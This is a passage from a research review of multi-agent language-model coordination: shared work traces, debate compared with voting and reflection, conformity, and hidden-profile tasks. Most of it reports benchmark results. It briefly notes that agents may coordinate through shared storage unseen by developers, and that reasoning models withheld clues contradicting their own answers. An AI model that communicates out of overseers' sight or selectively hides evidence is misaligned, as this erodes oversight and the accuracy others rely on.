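With 20 blocks and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, an improvement must be larger than 1.9 to guarantee an overall gain. In this task $\epsilon$ is zero because the program scores each block on its own contents. Refactoring a large program or drafting a legal contract would be much harder, since a local improvement can break a distant part of the work.

Rodriguez compared the method with a conversation among a coordinator, a proposer and a validator, and with a hierarchical method that always works on the worst block. All the methods used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and had 50 ticks to solve each problem. Each of the five methods had 270 trials, for a total of 1,350.

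| Difficulty | Pressure field | Conversation | Hierarchical control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86.7% | 33.3% | 4.4% |
| Medium | 43.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard | 15.6% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 48.5% | 11.1% | 1.5% |

The other two methods changed blocks in a fixed or random order without checking whether the changes helped, and each solved 0.4% of the problems.

Rodriguez concludes that implicit coordination outperforms explicit coordination on tasks like this one, but the two systems differ in more than their messages. The pressure-field system works on several blocks per tick, and the conversation works on only one. A program measures whether each pressure-field proposal helps, while the conversation relies on another small language model to approve changes. Verification by an outside program can, in theory, raise accuracy whether or not agents communicate. A fairer test would give the conversation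 the same program and let it work on as many blocks at once.

The number of agents also made no clear difference. On easy problems, the pressure-field method solved 25 of 30 with one agent, 28 with two and 25 with four. A single agent has nobody to coordinate with, so the method's advantage on these problems must come mainly from how the system scores, tests and selects changes.

The hierarchical method failed because it kept retrying the same block, a problem that has little to do with communication. It made one proposal per tick, always for the block with the highest pressure, and if the program rejected the proposal, that block still had the highest pressure. The program rejected 98.7% of the proposals, and two-thirds of the trials ended with no change to the schedule.

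The pressure-field system, whose agents work without messages, used about 617,000 tokens per trial, nearly four times the 161,000 used by the conversation system. Because it succeeded more often, it used 12% fewer tokens per solved problem (1.27 million against 1.45 million). The 12% saving depends on the mix of problems, since two-thirds of the conversation system's trials were on medium and hard problems, none of which it solved.

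The evidence for temporal decay is weak. The system solved 29 of 30 easy problems with decay and 26 of 30 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rodriguez expects the ranking of the methods to hold for stronger models but did not test any.

### Using a result that another agent saved

In Rodriguez's task, any agent could in principle repair the whole schedule alone. In the arithmetic runs by Abrahamsson and colleagues in October and November 2026, each of two linked agents needed a number that only the other could compute. Two researchers built separate versions of the experiment to see whether the results would hold.

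When two linked GPT-6 Astra agents shared a store, both answered correctly in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. When each agent instead had a private store that looked exactly the same, the number fell to zero in both versions. So the agents were using each other's results and could not finish the task without them.

Other models benefited much less than Claude Haiku 4.5. In the main study, both linked agents were right in 30 of 40 valid runs with Haiku in the first version and 39 of 50 in the second. The corresponding results were 15 of 49 and 8 of 50 with GPT-5 nano, none and 1 of 50 with Claude Sonnet 5, and none in either version with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

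Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so badly mainly because their linked agents rarely or never saved their numbers, so their partners had nothing to find. When the experimenters put the partner's number in the store at the start, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 48 of 50 runs in one version and all 50 in the other, and Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in every run. An agent also found nothing if it looked only once, before its partner had saved anything. In a variant where the GPT-6 Astra agents did not look again after their partners had written, both agents were right in 1 of 50 runs in one version and none in the other.

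GPT-6 Astra's linked agents saved their numbers equally often whether the store was shared or private, as one would expect if they were keeping notes for themselves. Abrahamsson and colleagues found no evidence that the agents meant to inform anyone. Developers should still treat shared storage as a possible communication channel, because agents can coordinate through it even if no one planned for it.

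The agents couldn't send messages in any condition, so the experiment doesn't show whether a message would have worked better than a saved number. If messages had been delivered directly, the partner would at least not have had to check the store at the right time.

### What shared work shows and hides

Shared work conveys results well. An agent can open the schedule to see where every meeting is, or read a number from the store without asking for it. But a finished result usually leaves out how the agent that produced it got there and how sure it was. In the store, a guess would look the same as a carefully checked answer, and no entry names its author.

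The schedule also doesn't show rejected changes. If an agent tries to move a meeting and the program rejects the change, the next agent may try the same thing. Rodriguez's system therefore keeps a separate record of rejected changes and adds up to three recent ones to later prompts, reworded as hints about what to try instead. These hints are similar to messages between agents, although the program writes them.

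An agent can't see what another agent intends to do until it acts, so two agents may start the same job. To prevent this, the agents in *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), which are based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, claim work from a list of unfinished parts in the shared document where they write code. An agent writes its name beside a part, waits 50 milliseconds and checks that its name is still there. If two agents claim the same part, the system keeps one name and the other agent looks for other work.

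The claims prevent agents from taking the same part, but they don't include how each agent plans to write its part. In 600 trials on six small programming tasks, the software merged every edit. A preliminary inspection of 60 trials still found conflicts of meaning, such as two agents declaring the same thing or using incompatible data types. Pugachev puts the rate of these conflicts at about 5–10% overall but also reports 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, so the frequency is unclear.

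Parallel agents were from 21.1% faster to 39.4% slower than agents working one after another in the same system, depending on the task. They also wrote much more code on some tasks, which accounts for part of the delay. Pugachev did not compare the shared document with messages.

Markers work only if agents keep them up to date. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, let agents with equal roles use a shared file to see what the others were doing and choose their own tasks. Agents had to lock the file before changing it, and some held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Cursor reports that twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. A simpler scheme rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This made the system more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks, for which no agent was responsible.

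A trace that was accurate when an agent left it can also be wrong by the time another agent reads it. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Waggle*, note that proposals based on private observations can become redundant, conflicting or stale when a group combines them. In their system, each record that agents pass to their neighbours has a limited lifetime, which shrinks every time an agent relays it. The record also includes measures of how much support and conflict its claim has met, so agents can see some of the doubt that a bare result would hide. With 64 agents on a task that divides information among them, Waggle succeeded 58.2% of the time, compared with about 15% for systems with fixed rules or short-lived exchanges. Waggle also trains its agents to decide when to act and what to pass on, so the gain cannot be attributed to expiry alone.

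## Experiments in which every agent has the same information

In the arithmetic runs, each linked agent needed a number that only its partner could compute. In most debate experiments, all agents receive the same question and evidence, so they could instead vote without exchanging messages, or each could reconsider its answer alone. Early experiments rarely compared debate with these methods, which use fewer tokens, and debate has looked weaker as researchers have added such comparisons.

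### The first results, from 2023

Du and colleagues ran the experiments that most later studies build on. Three GPT-3.5 agents debated each question, usually for two rounds. The researchers compared debate with a single answer, a single agent that critiqued and revised its own work, and, on three of the six tasks, a majority vote.

| Task | Single agent | Self-critique | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
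| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| School math (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Chess, strength of the chosen move | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0% | 68.3% | Not tested | 73.8% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9% | 57.7% | Not tested | 71.1% |
| Chess, legality of the move | 29.3% | 38.8% | Not tested | 45.2% |

Debate scored highest on every task and beat the vote by almost 13 points in arithmetic. The evidence from school math is weaker because, with 100 problems, each score has a standard error of nearly 4 points, about as large as debate's lead over the vote. Debate also required at least twice as many model calls as the vote, because every agent answered more than once.

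Du and colleagues left out the vote on the factual tasks because the agents' responses were hard to compare. Biographies are hard to compare, but MMLU questions are multiple choice, so a program could easily have counted the answers. Some or all of the 7-point gain over a single agent on MMLU may therefore come from having three answers.

### Debate against a vote

Choi and colleagues tested the vote systematically in 2025, with groups of five agents on seven benchmarks. Their vote counts the answers that agents give before they read one another's, so anyone who runs a debate could also take the vote without generating more tokens. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% and the vote 76.9%, while debate averaged 73.8% after two rounds and 70.5% after five. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single agent averaged 62.0% and the vote 72.4%, while debate averaged 69.3% after two rounds and 67.6% after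 five. With both models, two rounds of debate did better than a single agent but worse than the vote, so a comparison with a single agent alone would have made debate look successful.

| Benchmark | Qwen: vote | Qwen: two-round debate | Llama: vote | Llama: two-round debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0% | 76.0% | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 88.7% | 87.3% | 79.3% |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 79.4% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 78.7% |
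| MMLU, formal logic | 54.0% | 55.6% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 80.3% | 80.3% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.0% | 85.7% | 78.0% | 72.7% |
| HH-RLHF (which reply people prefer) | 48.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 52.3% |

Debate beat the vote on four benchmarks with Qwen and two with Llama, though never by more than 2.7 points. Qwen's average also depends heavily on the arithmetic task, and without it two-round debate averages 0.2 points more than the vote. With Llama, the vote still leads by 2.5 points when arithmetic is excluded, so the evidence against debate is stronger for Llama.

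Du and colleagues, by contrast, had found debate much more accurate than voting in arithmetic. The results probably differ because voting helped less in their 2023 experiments, where it raised accuracy by only 2 points over a single agent and left many errors for debate to correct. With Qwen, voting raised accuracy from 81.4% to 99.0%. Wrong sums rarely match one another, so the right answer usually gets the most votes, and further discussion can then do little except replace it with a wrong one.

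Choi and colleagues tested whether debate would do better than the vote in other set-ups. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate 94.0%, and the two tied on HellaSwag. When Qwen2.5-7B agents had different professional roles, two-round debate scored higher than the vote on medical questions (84.2% against 82.4%) but lower on GSM8K (80.3% against 93.7%).

They also changed the rules of debate to protect answers that are probably correct. Under one rule, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the majority of the previous round. Under another, an agent adopts the previous majority's answer with a probability of 30% and otherwise answers afresh. In five-round debates with Qwen2.5-7B, these rules raised average accuracy from 70.8% to 75.2% and 75.8% respectively. (The main comparison gives 70.5% for the ordinary debate.) The rules recovered most of the accuracy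 lost to extra discussion, but neither reached the 76.9% of a plain vote taken at the start, whatever the number of rounds.

The idealised debate in which agents never abandon a correct answer reached 82.9%, which shows that agents in ordinary debates find correct answers and then abandon them.

### Debate against thinking alone

A debating agent receives other agents' messages and another chance to think. To separate these effects, *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with private reflection. Agents in both conditions had the same questions, prompts and number of rounds, but the reflecting agents saw only their own earlier answers. The October 2026 experiments used groups of three agents running on Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 4 E4B.

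Three rounds of debate raised accuracy over a vote on the first answers by 1.2 points with both Qwen and Gemma and by 0.5 points with Llama, though the confidence interval for Llama includes zero. Debate took four model calls per agent, compared with one for the vote. Debate's gains over private reflection were inconclusive with Qwen and Gemma. The gain was larger with Llama, mainly because private reflection made Llama less accurate.

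These comparisons leave out questions with numerical answers, on which voting did best in Choi and colleagues' experiments. They also leave out questions for which the program could not read at least one agent's answer. Most of those failures occurred in the first round, so including those questions would have put the vote at a disadvantage.

Debate had a clearer effect on shared errors. Compared with reflection, it increased the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 percentage points with Qwen, 3.6 with Gemma and 7.4 with Llama.

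In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran groups of ten identical agents for three rounds on GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school math problems with large, unusual ones, and on questions from hard MMLU subjects. Besides debate and self-correction, they tested a further control in which agents received other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. If debate helps because of what the messages contain, it should beat this control.

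| Questions and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated messages | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
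| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard compared with a single answer, but so did both controls. Self-correction was more accurate than debate in all six cases and used less than half as many tokens. Debate was significantly less accurate than the better control in four cases, three of which used only 100 questions. The differences with Llama were inconclusive.

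The design may also have made debate less effective. To save space, Bertalanič and Fortuna cut each message to about 140 tokens, so agents often read only part of an argument. They also listed the most confident agents first, which may have given them extra influence.

In November 2026, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested how accurate a vote could be with the tokens that a debate uses. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds, using an average of 19,571 tokens per question. He also collected 16 independent answers to each question and estimated how a vote's accuracy rises as it counts more of them. Debate scored 56.7%, 1.5 points below this voting curve, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points below to 3.5 above. Even all 16 answers together used fewer tokens than the debate, at 13,982. When he extended the pool to 24 answers, the gap widened to 2.6 points.

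This result is consistent with debate helping slightly, hurting slightly or having no effect. The difference in unanimity was much larger. After debate, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

### Conformity

An agent conforms when it adopts an answer because others hold it, whether or not their reasoning is sound. A transcript can't establish conformity, since a conforming agent can still write a plausible justification. Batra and colleagues therefore made agents answer immediately after reading the others' responses, before writing any reasoning.

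Of the Qwen agents that later changed their answer in a debate, 65.4% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22.3% of those that changed their answer during private reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. Many agents had therefore settled on an answer before they wrote the argument for it. But an early decision isn't always conformity, because an agent could also recognise a good argument as soon as it reads one.

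Batra and colleagues also measured what makes a message influence its reader. Seeing another agent's bare answer typically multiplied a Qwen agent's likelihood of choosing that answer, relative to its own, by about 1.8. Seeing the reasoning without the final answer multiplied it by about 3.7. Agents therefore respond to more than the number of agents giving each answer, unlike in the model behind Choi and colleagues' martingale theorem. But they don't respond only to the argument, because labelling another agent's response as the reader's own earlier answer, without changing a word, made it more influential with all three models.

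The group results fit a strong pull towards the majority. When three agents started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, the final answer was the original majority's 73% to 83% of the time. A majority vote would have produced the same answer in those cases without discussion. After twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the debating groups that had disagreed at the start were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting groups. On the questions with known answers, three debating agents were by then equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, and three reflecting agents to 1.70 to 2.10.

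In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates, agents adopted the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, including cases where that answer was correct. Limiting what agents read reduced this only slightly. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents that read two others adopted the most common answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% for agents that read all nine.

Correct answers can disappear in this process. In Qwen's debates on MMLU-Hard, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer on 74.3% of the questions, but the group chose it on only 60.7%. Conformity accounts for only part of this gap, because with ten agents and four options, at least one agent will often be right by luck, and because a vote without discussion also discards correct answers that only a few agents hold.

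*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) measures conformity by how often an agent gives up a correct answer when others disagree. In its tests on CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Pro, groups could lose useful disagreements this way even when they were more accurate than a single agent. Conformity can also hurt the more capable agents in a group. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports that accuracy can fall after debate even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones, and that debate always lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA. Choi and colleagues found that debate lowered accuracy on that benchmark with Llama but raised it with Qwen, so the effect varies between models.

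Agents sometimes fail for reasons other than conformity. Ministral agents on GSM-Hard abandoned correct answers 70% of the time after reading what others wrote, but they agreed with one another less after debate than after self-correction. Unrelated messages alone lowered their accuracy from 48.3% to 31.3%, more than half of the total drop to 20.7%. Much of the harm seems to come from the extra text distracting the agents from their own work.

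### Lost diversity

Agreement may hurt a group more if its members begin with different ideas. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) studied this in *The Interaction Tax*, using Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11 automatically scored problems, such as packing circles into a square or finding a short route through 100 cities. Each model was best at some problems. In August 2026, the researchers reported how much each way of working together raised or lowered scores, which run from 0 to 1, compared with independent attempts.

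| Method | Copies of one model | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents revise one solution in turn | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| A solver, a reviewer and a refiner | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Independent proposals, which one model then combines | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Ann and colleagues conclude that mixed teams lose their advantage when agents read one another's complete solutions. Independent proposals avoid this because each agent finishes its own attempt before any model compares the attempts. The losses are measured against a strong baseline, because a mixed team's independent attempts already include the best work of three different models.

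The averages cover only eight tasks, and one of them, a minimisation problem associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, has an outsized effect. Without it, revising in turn and using a reviewer both have average effects within 0.02 of zero, whether the team mixes models or uses copies of one. Debate among mixed models still does badly.

The direct measure of diversity also does not clearly support the conclusion. Ann and colleagues report that the average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 after interaction. Their appendix shows that 0.229 is the figure for the method in which one model combines independent proposals, and that method did not lower mixed teams' scores. After debate the distance was 0.312, almost the same as without interaction. The experiments show that mixed teams can do worse after debate, but they do not show that the teams' solutions became more alike.

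According to the conference abstract of *The Interaction Tax*, the first round of interaction made solutions to open-ended tasks worse 57% of the time, because agents converged on one answer. In the full paper, this figure is 17 of 30 runs on two mathematical optimisation problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the solver, reviewer and refiner in every run, so the result can't be due to different models becoming more alike. With only 30 runs, 57% is also hard to distinguish from an even chance.

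### Genuine correction

Debate can also produce corrections that a vote could not. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, the task is to find the sum of the whole numbers on the faces of a cube. Each corner is labelled with the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there, and the corner labels add up to 1001. Three agents chose three different options, so a vote would have been tied. After reading one another's responses, all three chose the correct answer, 31.

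This answer is much easier for an agent to check than to find. The sum over the corners equals the product of three totals, one for each pair of opposite faces. Since 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13, those totals must be 7, 11 and 13, which add up to 31. Du and colleagues also describe debates in which every agent was wrong at first and the group still reached the right answer.

Ann and colleagues found larger gains on two problems with strict rules. In the knapsack problem, the agent must choose valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. In the second problem, it must choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to 100 with no three evenly spaced, so 3, 7 and 11 can't all appear. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a valid solution in 15 runs of each method.

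| Problem | Eight independent attempts, best one kept | Agent revises alone | Separate reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 0% | 13% | 47% |
| No three evenly spaced numbers | 0% | 7% | 73% |

The reviewer was another copy of Gemini with instructions to list specific errors. It also received the checking program's score, so its critique used information from outside the conversation. This fits the theory that, with outside verification, discussion can correct mistakes more reliably than it introduces them.

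In debates on the same problems, mixed teams produced a valid knapsack solution in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for copies of one model. On the evenly spaced numbers problem, mixed teams produced no valid solutions, while copies of one model produced them in 6 of 10 runs. Ann and colleagues suggest that critique helps when a fault is easy to locate, since an agent can detect an overweight knapsack by adding up the weights, while a forbidden triple could be anywhere in a long list. That explanation does not fit the Gemini runs, in which the reviewer helped most with the forbidden triples.

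A high rate of correction isn't enough to justify a debate. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers in each round and abandoned only 6.9% of their right ones, but the group still did worse than agents that revised alone. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, debate was only 1.7 points more accurate than a control in which the messages were about other questions, a difference of about four questions in 250. Agents might therefore make many of the same corrections on a second attempt without a debate.

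### Mixed models, better prompts and harder tasks

Supporters of debate can reply that many of these experiments put it at a disadvantage by using copies of one small model and a prompt that invites agreement. Du and colleagues had already noticed that agents were too "agreeable". Prompts that encouraged agents to trust their own solutions led to longer debates and better answers. Giving the agents different roles raised accuracy on MMLU from 71.1% to 74.2%. In a test with 20 math problems, ChatGPT alone solved 14 and Google's Bard alone solved 11, but together they solved 17.

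Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) develop this reply in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* They argue that agents told to agree will drop informative disagreements, while agents told to win will mislead. In their alternative, ColMAD, two agents are told to add missing evidence, accept each other's valid points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. The agents must support their claims with quotations, which the system checks for an exact match. If their first answers agree, the system skips the debate. Otherwise, a judge model reads the exchange and decides.

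The main task was to find errors in text written by GPT-4. Chen and colleagues used the F2 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding errors more than it penalises false alarms. They ran the main comparison ten times:

| First agent and judge | Second agent | Better agent alone | Agreement-seeking debate | ColMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
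| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | Mistral Small | 81.0 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Small | 77.3 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

ColMAD beat agreement-seeking debate with every pair of agents, so the instructions agents receive affect the results. In three of the four pairs, it also beat the better agent working alone. In the fourth, GPT-4o mini would have done better alone than with Mistral Small, which scored only 62.4 by itself.

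When each method used about 14,700 tokens per item, ColMAD also outperformed a vote over 14 answers from either GPT-4o mini or Llama. A vote over answers from both models levelled off at about 82, even with 28 calls. Among these experiments, this is the best evidence that agents with the same information can gain from talking. However, ColMAD's quotation check and judge, which the voting systems lacked, may also have contributed to the gain.

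Different models have complementary knowledge on this task. Chen and colleagues calculate that someone who always knew which of two models to believe could avoid between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors. Ann and colleagues' results suggest that choosing among independent answers can be a safer way to use these differences than discussion, at least when a program can score the answers. Many error-detection tasks have no such program, so discussion may be more useful for them.

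There is little evidence that debate helps more on harder questions. Chen and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-7B with Llama 3.1 8B and found no gain on GSM8K, where Qwen alone scored about 91%. On the harder competition problems of AIME 2024, the pair scored 20.0% with 16 calls, compared with 13.3% for Qwen, a difference of two problems out of 30. With four or eight calls, the pair did worse than Qwen. Bertalanič and Fortuna deliberately chose difficult questions and found no benefit from debate.

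The best-known commercial models in these experiments, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2024 and 2025. Batra and colleagues tested only models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that his results may not hold for frontier models. A stronger model may recognise sound arguments better, which would make debate more useful. But it also starts with fewer wrong answers to correct, so by the correction threshold, even a small tendency to abandon correct answers could cancel the gain.

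## Experiments in which information is divided among the agents

Messages should have their clearest advantage over a vote when the evidence is divided among the agents, because they can then give agents facts they could not otherwise learn. In practice, groups of language models often fail to mention the decisive facts, or read them and still choose wrongly.

### The hidden-profile task

Most of these experiments adapt a task that the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985 to study human groups. In the task, all members know a set of facts that favour a wrong option. Each member also holds private facts, and the group must pool these to see that another option is better.

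Suppose three agents must choose between two venues, the Mill and the Hall, and every advantage counts equally. All three know that the Mill is cheaper and closer. Only agent A knows that the Hall has step-free access, only B knows that it has a kitchen, and only C knows that it is quieter. The Hall has three advantages and the Mill has two, but each agent at first knows of two for the Mill and one for the Hall.

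| Private facts disclosed | Advantages each agent counts (Mill to Hall) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 1 for all three | The Mill wins unanimously |
| A's | 2 to 1 for A, 2 to 2 for B and C | A prefers the Mill, and B and C are undecided |
| A's and B's | 2 to 2 for A and B, 2 to 3 for C | C prefers the Hall, and A and B are undecided |
| All | 2 to 3 for all three | The Hall wins unanimously |

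A vote fails here even though each agent reasons correctly from what it knows. Asking each agent 100 times would produce 300 votes for the Mill. Three one-line messages solve the problem, although no agent prefers the Hall until it has heard from both others. In theory, messages add information only when agents hold useful private evidence, and this task guarantees that they do.

People find such tasks hard too. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) summarises decades of research in which group members mostly discussed what they all already knew. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested human groups on three hidden-profile tasks. Discussion raised the groups' accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. Discussion raised the accuracy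 of GPT-4.1 agents from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% with all the facts.

### The PACE test

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built a larger version of the task for the PACE paper of November 2026. Each item has four candidates, each scored from 1 to 5 on ten equally weighted criteria. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B see the same four criteria, which favour a decoy. The other six criteria favour the target, and each agent sees two of them, so some criteria reach more than one agent.

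Each agent sees the decoy leading by 6 points, but the target wins 38 to 32 over all ten criteria. These totals fit if the decoy scores 5 and the target 2 on each shared criterion, with the scores reversed on the divided ones. An agent then counts 24 points for the decoy and 18 for the target, and must know five of the six divided criteria to see the target ahead.

| Condition (200 items) | Accuracy | Tokens per item |
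|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Debate, with all the evidence from the second round | 81.5% | 25,668 |
| Random choice among the four candidates | 25.0% | None |
| Debate with irrelevant messages | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Debate | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote among the five agents | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote over 30 answers | 1.0% | 23,002 |

One agent with all the evidence nearly always chose the target, so the scoring is easy for this model. Adding votes lowered accuracy because most agents made the same mistake. A single answer based on one agent's view was right about 14% of the time, compared with 7.7% for five votes and 1.0% for 30 votes.

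Debate beat the five-agent vote by 10.5 points, and the 30-answer vote by 17.2 points with nearly the same number of tokens. Its lead over the best vote of any size up to five was only 3.5 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero. Beating the vote doesn't show that the content of the messages helped. The vote scores badly because agents reliably pick the decoy, so anything that moves them away from it, even confusion, will raise accuracy. Guessing without using the evidence would have been more accurate than debate.

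The control with irrelevant messages illustrates this. It replaced the agents' messages with text about other items, trimmed or repeated to the same length. In exploratory logs, when all five agents had chosen the decoy, an agent abandoned it 63.0% of the time after reading irrelevant messages, but only 4.4% of the time in an ordinary debate, where each agent mostly read that all the others agreed with it.

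The control's lead of 6.5 points over ordinary debate could be due to chance, since its 95% interval also includes zero. The control used 48% more tokens, and its messages were not entirely neutral because the same four candidate names recur in every item. The test shows no benefit from the messages' content, but it doesn't establish that the content did harm.

Incomplete disclosure may explain part of the failure. Agents mentioned 62.6% of their private criteria in their first messages, and on only 12 of the 200 items did every agent mention all of its own. Debate was right on 33.3% of those 12 items and 17.3% of the others. But the control was also more accurate on those 12 items (37.5% against 24.0%), although its agents never read the messages. The items may have been easier, or the difference may be noise. Even with complete disclosure, debate was far less accurate than a single agent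 with the same facts, which was right 92.5% of the time.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran two smaller exploratory tests. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 14B answered all 50 hidden-profile items correctly when it had all the evidence, but none when the evidence was divided among copies of it, whether the copies voted or debated. Reasoning that the other agents could not read made up 94% of its text, so its messages may have contained too few details.

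The other test divided three requirements of a short Python program among three Llama agents and ran unit tests on their final programs. Over 80 tasks, debate produced a passing program 8.7 percentage points more often than debate with irrelevant messages (interval −1.3 to 18.8). This result is the more encouraging of the two, but it is also inconclusive because the interval includes zero.

### Facts that agents do not share

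Li and colleagues' HiddenBench benchmark has 65 hidden-profile tasks in ordinary language. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate a group of people. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and that a bridge leads there. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These two facts rule out the bridge only when combined. A similar pair of facts rules out the tunnel to East Town. The remaining option is North Hill, which looks the least attractive based on the shared facts alone.

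Across 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, groups with divided information averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro groups did best, at 67.1%, but a single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent with all the facts scored about 98%. Discussion did not improve accuracy for GPT-5 Nano groups. A model's accuracy with full information was a poor predictor of its groups' accuracy.

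GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents could usually solve with full information and rarely without it. The tasks therefore suit experiments on divided information, but the size of the gap between results with and without full information doesn't indicate how often real teams face such problems.

To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 of the tasks:

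| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message includes everything it knows | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Forced disclosure nearly eliminated the failures, so these models can use the missing facts once they have them. A summary helped GPT-4.1 much less, since a summary contains only facts already mentioned in the discussion. The gains may be smaller elsewhere, because ordinary discussion scored unusually low in this test. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.3% here, compared with 55.0% on the whole benchmark.

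Asking agents to share information is less effective than forcing them to. On three tasks with GPT-4.1, accuracy was 20.0% with an ordinary cooperative prompt and 46.7% when agents were told to share all information. Accuracy stayed low with longer discussions. It was 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after fifteen and 13.3% after twenty, although these differences are uncertain with so few tasks.

Larger groups have more private facts to share. Discussion improved accuracy by 34.8 points in groups of three and 25.0 in groups of four, but only 0.6 in groups of seven. The decline was uneven, as groups of six gained 19.7 points. Each group size above four was tested on only five tasks.

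Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, found that reasoning models tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold clues that contradicted it. In a hidden profile, the group needs those contrary clues to reach the right answer.

### Questions that agents do not ask

HiddenBench agents don't know that they each have different information. An agent that assumes everyone has read the same facts has no reason to repeat its own or to ask for more. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents about the difference, accuracy on the three tasks rose to 36.7%, about half that of a single agent with full information.

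Some agents work out for themselves that the information is divided among them. In the transcripts, the more successful models remarked on unfamiliar facts ("Your point about the dam is new to me") and asked what else the others knew. Weaker models agreed on East Town before the relevant facts had come up.

The exchange-then-decide procedure makes up for agents' failure to ask each other questions, without telling them that the information is divided. For two rounds, each agent must give one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the procedure raised accuracy from 4.3% to 74.3%. The request for a counterargument probably matters as much as the request for facts, because in a hidden profile the private facts count against the leading option,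 but Li and colleagues did not test the two requests separately.

A designer can instead have a controller do the asking. In Consilience, a system by Babu and colleagues, the controller monitors how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree and whether recent messages contain anything new. It chooses one of four interventions: challenge the leading answer, clarify a disagreement, ask for an unshared fact, or bring in an agent that has said little. For the first two, it calls on the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's, and for the other two, on the agent that has spoken least.

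Babu and colleagues report that this improved accuracy over fixed and unstructured discussion in tests of 12 models on tasks like HiddenBench's. In some cases, the groups did better than agents that had all the evidence from the start.

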